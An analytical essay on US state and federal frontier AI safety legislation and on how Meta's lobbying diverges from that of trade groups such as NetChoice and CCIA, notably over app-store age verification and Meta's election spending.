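Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to a rewrite. According to City & State New York (2025), Hochul's opening proposal was almost word for word SB 53, and legislators strengthened it in only a handful of places. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the 72-hour deadline survived and that the state will set up a new office to oversee developers when the law takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 had become the milder alternative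 three months after CCIA and Chamber of Progress had asked Newsom to veto it.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed the California and New York laws but also required large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, with audits beginning in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the main step beyond the other two states.

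NetChoice objected mainly to the bill's audits. In testimony on 26 May 2026, NetChoice (2026) also complained about undefined terms, asking whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would count as "unreasonable". A week later, in a letter asking Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill, NetChoice (2026) argued that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for failing audits when there were no agreed standards for conducting them or certifying the auditors. It suggested that Pritzker could strike only the audit section if he liked the rest of the bill.

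This is a reasonable practical objection, but it supports a delay better than a veto. NetChoice conceded that qualified auditors could eventually emerge, and a legal requirement creates demand for them. Legislators had already moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could conduct audits.

NetChoice's complaint closely resembles Meta's 2024 objection to "standards that don't exist". But TechNet and the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate also questioned how the audits would work, so NetChoice may not have taken the idea from Meta. Meta does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 315, though it is one of the companies the law was written to cover. No position from CCIA or Chamber of Progress appears in coverage of the bill.

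OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, although OpenAI was a member of NetChoice by January 2026. NetChoice noted in its letter that its views were not necessarily those of its members. At least one large member publicly disagreed, so the letter is poor evidence of what Meta wanted. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

### The compelled speech argument

In 2024, NetChoice won a challenge to California's child safety reports, which the Ninth Circuit found were probably compelled speech. Hedger used that ruling in one argument against the RAISE Act, saying that New York was making the same mistake by requiring AI companies to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm". If courts agreed, they could strike down much of every frontier AI law, since these laws mostly require disclosure.

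Both kinds of law make a company write about harm its product might cause, even if the company thinks the danger is imaginary. The duty is much the same for every large developer, which would help a trade association bring a facial challenge.

Frontier AI frameworks, however, differ from California's child safety reports, which required companies to judge whether content might harm children. The Ninth Circuit objected that this made the companies censors for the state. Frontier AI frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, so a developer can write one without deciding which lawful speech is harmful.

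Courts also give states more freedom to require companies to disclose plain facts about their own products. SB 53 requires some such facts, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, but an assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. The state does not tell developers what their frameworks must conclude, which weakens the claim that it is dictating their speech, but they still have to publish something. A court could uphold the factual requirements and block those for risk assessments.

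The Assembly committee also quotes Anthropic's view that SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already do. A company's past willingness to publish makes the burden look smaller, but it doesn't settle whether a state can force the company to continue.

The 2024 ruling binds federal district courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, so it was only persuasive authority when NetChoice used it against New York's RAISE Act. NetChoice did not use the argument in either of its 2026 submissions on Illinois's SB 315, even though that law also requires published frameworks.

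It is unclear whether anyone has made this argument in court against a frontier AI law. In a related case, xAI sued in April 2026 over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side with claims under the First and Fourteenth Amendments, according to a July comment by NetChoice (2026), whose members include xAI. That law concerns unequal treatment by AI systems, so a ruling on it would not decide whether states can require reports on catastrophic risk.

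### The 2025 moratorium

Congress could override all these state laws at once by passing a federal law, which is known as federal preemption. In spring 2025, House Republicans added a provision to President Donald Trump's tax bill that would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. In a letter to the Senate, NetChoice called the ban a "temporary pause" that would spare companies from 50 different sets of rules and give the federal government time to write its own.

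Meta supported the ban openly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes Meta, NetChoice, TechNet and Google, along with less obvious supporters such as the Meat Institute. It does not include CCIA or Chamber of Progress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the ban a top priority for companies like Meta, but found that companies had largely left the lobbying to trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce. Because Meta supported the ban publicly, the campaign for it is much better evidence of a shared aim than any of the state veto letters.

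The campaign won over the White House's technology advisers and Republican leaders in Congress, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban.

### The executive order and the FTC

Trump again called for a single federal standard in November 2025. Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, then dropped it (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). In December, Trump instead signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

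The order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its existing ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers. The FTC published a draft policy statement in July 2026. NetChoice had welcomed the order, but in its comment of 31 July it pointed out that the statement would not have the force of law, and that Congress had written no express preemption into the relevant part of the FTC Act. A company that broke a state law and relied on the FTC's guidance would have no real defence. NetChoice asked the FTC to recommend that Congress pass a statute instead.

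NetChoice also wanted the company that offers an AI product to the public, not the developer of the underlying model, to be responsible for telling consumers about the product. This is a version of the 2024 argument about misuse, and it would help any company that supplies models to others, including Meta. Although NetChoice sought federal control in its comment, it also warned that the First Amendment limits the FTC as much as the states, and it asked for protection for companies that follow state laws in good faith.

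### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state regulation of AI model development for three years and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice called it "a great start" but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", so its complaint about state audits was not only that rules would differ between states.

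Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors had narrowed its preemption of state law, according to Capitol Releases, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised version. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would still override state safeguards and give whistleblowers nowhere to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in September.

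In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The senators had published no text by mid-September. The bill could leave the industry with a harder choice than the 2025 moratorium did, because it would override state laws but add a federal power to block releases that none of the four state bills' final requirements included.

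Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to pass major AI legislation before the November elections.

### The states' case against preemption

Members of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. Officials in all 50 states criticised it, including some Republican attorneys general, who would have lost the power to enforce existing AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against unauthorised AI use of musicians' work. Even Senator Ron Johnson, who was less hostile to it, thought ten years "might be a little long".

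State officials also argue that they are acting because the federal government has not. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) cited the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy. Illinois legislators gave a similar reason for going ahead after Trump's order. In a November 2025 letter opposing preemption, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) added that states can adapt quickly. Utah passed an AI law in 2024 and updated it a year later to address mental health chatbots.

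NetChoice argues that AI services cross state borders, so developers would have to follow the strictest or most confusing state's rules everywhere. This concern is serious for AI law in general, which ranges from deepfakes to hiring, but weaker for frontier safety laws, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard. The audits are the main exception, and a fourth state could add other requirements. OpenAI has endorsed this route to a common standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", while NetChoice continues to ask Congress for a federal one.

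## Where Meta and the trade groups disagree

Critics often describe the trade groups as fronts for the companies that fund them. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the big platforms, accuses Meta, Google, Apple and others of "hiding behind a front group", NetChoice. When NetChoice sued over Maryland's Kids Code in February 2025, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said Google and Meta had funded the lawsuit and called it "bought and paid for". In Pluribus News, Jordan Teuscher, a Republican legislator from Utah, accused NetChoice and its members of playing "good cop, bad cop". On this view, Meta can sound cooperative when it meets legislators while NetChoice prepares to sue.

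The groups reply that they do not speak for any single company. Chamber of Progress (2026) said that it keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree". NetChoice and Meta have issued similar disclaimers, but disclaimers are easy to write. A better test of the groups' independence is an issue on which Meta and other large members want opposite things. The clearest example is app-store age verification, which requires app stores, rather than individual apps, to check users' ages and obtain parental consent.

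### Who should check ages

Meta wants app stores to check users' ages. Apple and Google, which run the two largest app stores, want the apps to do it. Each side wants to avoid the cost. The company responsible would need a complex system for handling minors' personal data and could face many expensive lawsuits, according to *Meta, app makers launch Washington lobby to fight Apple and Google* (Birnbaum, 2025).

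Meta argues that parents would rather approve all their children's apps in one place. The sponsor of a Louisiana bill said the effect on privacy would be small because app stores already hold the information they need. The App Association, a lobby group backed by Apple, objects that stores would have to send age information to developers whenever someone downloads an app. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) points out that the rule doesn't cover children who open social media in a web browser.

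Meta compares the app store to a liquor store that checks customers' IDs. Apple answers that the app store is more like a shopping mall and Meta is the liquor store. Apple's analogy seems closer, because an app store can check a child's age once, but only the app controls what the child sees afterwards. That is a reason to regulate apps as well, but it doesn't show that the app store is the wrong place for the first check.

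Utah passed the first app-store law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Meta lobbied for the Utah and Louisiana laws. It also joined X and Snap in a statement saying "We applaud Texas". Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, reportedly called the Texas governor to ask for a veto, according to Privacy Daily's *Louisiana App Store Bill Draws Contentious Debate at Senate Markup* (2025).

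### How the three groups responded

A July 2025 Bloomberg story, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), reported that the effect was different at each of the three trade groups.

Meta left Chamber of Progress in 2024, while Apple and Google remained members. The group then campaigned more aggressively against all age verification bills. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said he understood why a company might try to direct legislators towards its rivals, but he said most legislators did not want to intervene in "a squabble between big tech giants". Bloomberg did not report why Meta left. The dispute over age checks is a plausible reason, but the group may also have found it easier to oppose the bills strongly once Meta had gone.

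Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that Meta tried and failed to persuade CCIA to stop working against bills that Meta supported. Meta acknowledged only that it does not always agree with CCIA. If the two people are right, Meta could not veto CCIA's positions, at least on this subject. Kovacevich had told Brunswick Review (2022) that companies in several associations he knew had ended up "vetoing each other back and forth", which made the groups less effective.

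Meta stayed in NetChoice, which opposes every age verification law regardless of who has to do the checking. In July 2025, NetChoice had ten active lawsuits over these laws, some of them against laws that Meta preferred. Its witness at the Louisiana hearing in May, Jason Saine, opposed Meta's side, saying the app-store approach was not what "a majority" of people in the tech industry wanted. Privacy Daily's *Tech Industry Divided Over Advancing Louisiana App Store Bill* (2025) notes that Meta, Google and X all belonged to NetChoice at the time. Meta and X supported the bill, and Google opposed it.

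NetChoice would probably have opposed the bill whatever most of its members wanted, because it also fights age checks that Meta would have to carry out. Saine's remark therefore may not mean that NetChoice sides with the majority of its members. Its position fits both its free speech principles and Google's interests, and the Louisiana hearing does not show which of the two explains it.

### CCIA's lawsuit against Texas

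CCIA challenged Texas's App Store Accountability Act in court on 16 October 2025. Meta was paying dues to CCIA that year. A student group also sued, and Judge Robert Pitman heard the two cases together. On 23 December he blocked the law, which was due to take effect on 1 January, and Texas appealed the same day, according to The National Law Review.

In his 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, Pitman found that the law imposed age checks, parental consent and compelled speech on app developers as well as app stores. Meta would therefore have had duties under the law it had applauded, and CCIA's lawsuit protected it from some of them. Meta presumably considered those duties acceptable in exchange for moving the main burden to Apple and Google.

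CCIA's *Judge Denies Texas’ Request to Enforce Its App Store Law* (2026) announced that Pitman had also refused to let Texas enforce the law during the appeal. But on 28 May 2026, three judges on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, paused the injunction without giving reasons, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026) reported. In a fuller order on 4 June, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) described the law as a way to help parents supervise downloads and purchases. According to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026), the judges thought Texas would probably win, and they kept the law in effect for the rest of the appeal.

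CCIA, Meta's own trade association, then asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction. The justices refused on 6 July in a single sentence, the outcome Meta wanted. Texas could therefore enforce the law while the litigation continued, as Cobler and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*. In its case summary, *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that the Fifth Circuit treated app stores as engaging only in commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. The foundation had joined a brief on CCIA's side, as had Chamber of Progress.

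Patriot Voices, the conservative group that Issue One had found received NetChoice funding, also opposed the law. In June 2026 it told the Supreme Court that the law "unconstitutionally intrudes" on parents' relationships with their children, according to MediaPost's *App Store Restrictions Violate Parental Rights, Conservative Group Argues* (2026). NetChoice made its grant two years before the brief, so the grant does not show that NetChoice paid for the brief. Still, Patriot Voices would be an odd group for NetChoice to support if NetChoice were simply a front for Meta.

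### The coalitions Meta turned to

Meta had already found other allies in April 2025, when it launched the Coalition for a Competitive Mobile Experience with Spotify and Match Group, which owns dating apps. Another member, Garmin, wants its smartwatches to work well with Apple's and Google's products. The coalition lobbies for app-store age verification and for laws against what its members consider unfair treatment by the two companies. Birnbaum reports that the coalition also planned to help the Justice Department with its antitrust cases against Apple and Google.

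Those aims would be hard to pursue through CCIA, which led the advertising against an antitrust bill in 2022. Meta includes the new coalition on its list of associations for 2025.

Meta's link to the Digital Childhood Alliance is less certain. The alliance campaigns for app-store laws and describes itself as a coalition of child safety advocates and other organisations. It had more than 100 member organisations in July 2025 and claimed more than 170 in 2026, when Read testified for it before a Maryland committee (*Proponent Testimony on HB 1179*). Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that Meta was helping to fund the alliance. Meta said it had collaborated with the alliance, but neither Meta nor the alliance directly answered questions about funding. Meta's 2025 list omits the alliance, although Meta calls that list only representative.

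The alliance's executive director, Casey Stefanski, faced repeated questions about its funding at the Louisiana hearing. She said the alliance was "happy" that Meta supported the bill but refused to name any tech companies that gave it money. The Deseret News piece says she eventually admitted that tech companies funded it, and then treats Meta's funding as fact. Bloomberg's three sources make Meta's funding likely, but nobody has published a payment record.

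If Bloomberg's sources are right, the accusation that Meta uses a front group fits the Digital Childhood Alliance better than NetChoice. NetChoice publicly names Meta as a member, so legislators can take that into account when it testifies. Louisiana's senators asked the alliance about its backers and did not get a full answer. Apple has used a similar method through The App Association, which ran advertisements claiming that pornography companies backed the app-store bills. The adult industry's main lobby denied pushing for the bills.

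### Four committees for state elections

Meta also began spending heavily on state elections. It supports four political committees, which it names on its website. News reports call them super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates.

| Committee | Focus | Known sums |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | State candidates of both parties | $45 million from Meta; $22 million refunded in July and August 2026 |
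| Mobilising Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California | California | $20 million from Meta in 2025; $3 million refunded in August 2026 |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | $2.75 million raised and $1.36 million spent in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | – |

The figures for the first two committees come from a New York Times report cited in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The figures for the third come from ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*.

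Reports usually give Meta's total as $65 million but disagree about where it went. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* divides it among all four committees. Demand Progress' *Zuckerberg Funds Pro-AI PACs After Letting Chatbots Flirt with Minors* (2026), citing Politico, attributes it to two. The two largest contributions alone add up to $65 million, so Forge the Future's money either passed through another committee or was in addition to that total. Texas Scorecard found that Meta gave Forge the Future $1.365 million directly in February 2026, which makes it more likely that the money was additional.

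Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a political committee, in September 2025 and presented it mainly as a response to the growing number of state AI laws. A Democratic consulting firm and a Republican strategist run it. According to CIO Dive, Meta said the committee would back candidates who defended American technology companies, supported progress in AI and favoured "putting parents in charge". The last aim closely matches Meta's case for app-store age verification.

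In Texas, Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million on Republicans before the March primary. About $495,000 of it supported Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta's committees also spent money on at least four legislative races in Illinois. In California, its committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

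By the end of August, Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The remaining $40 million was more than NetChoice or CCIA took in during 2024.

The AI industry's committees struggled to turn their spending into victories in the November elections, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost, but it is mainly about Leading the Future, a committee that Meta does not run. It is unclear how many of Meta's own candidates won, and even a full count would not show how many of them won because of Meta's money.

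The election committees are weaker evidence of a split with the trade groups than the mobile coalition is, because NetChoice and CCIA already opposed several of the AI bills that worried Meta. The committees gave Meta control over which candidates to support, without having to ask Google or Apple.

### Where members' interests divide

The app-store dispute counts against the critics' simplest charge, that the trade groups are mere fronts for Meta. CCIA challenged a law that Meta supported, and took the case to the Supreme Court, which shows that a group can work against Meta when its large members disagree. It is harder to dismiss the weaker charge that the groups are useful to Meta when those members agree. Meta, Google and Snap want much the same result when NetChoice challenges limits on feeds or warning labels, so the lawsuit serves all of them.

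Meta kept paying NetChoice and CCIA while they fought bills it favored, presumably because it valued their other work more. Chamber of Progress was easier to give up because it has no comparable record of suing states.

In June 2026, Meta dropped its opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on protecting minors online. The campaign group Fight for the Future, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, linked the change to reports that the White House would combine the bill with federal preemption of state AI laws and the App Store Accountability Act. Meta had lobbied for both additions. NetChoice wants preemption but opposes the age checks that the App Store Accountability Act would require, so a combined bill would force it to decide which matters more.

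### Whether frontier AI divides them too

Frontier AI bills have so far not split the members this way. An app-store law helps Meta and hurts Apple and Google because it moves a duty from Meta to them. The state AI laws give every large developer roughly the same duties, so Meta and Google can both gain by weakening them. Their election spending also suggests a shared interest. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that tech interests, including both companies, supplied at least 20 percent of the money given to outside groups in California's legislative races. The industry said it wanted to protect innovation from overregulation.

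There is some disagreement over AI, but OpenAI has been the clearest dissenter so far, backing the Illinois audit law that NetChoice opposed. Open models could cause a sharper conflict. A developer can watch for misuse and cut off users only if it runs the model on its own servers, so a law that required developers to monitor or withdraw dangerous models would burden an open developer far more. Closed developers might accept such a law, or even welcome it, because it would hurt a competitor.

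California's SB 1047 nearly caused this conflict in 2024, because open models were central to Meta's objections but not to the trade groups' joint letter urging a veto. The difference stayed hidden because all the signers had other reasons to oppose the bill. Meta also had the AI Alliance to argue for open models, much as it later used the mobile coalition to argue for app-store checks.

A bill that exempted closed models, or regulated open ones more strictly, would remove those shared reasons. NetChoice might then have to side with either Meta or OpenAI, or take no position. How much this would matter to Meta depends on whether it keeps releasing its best models openly.
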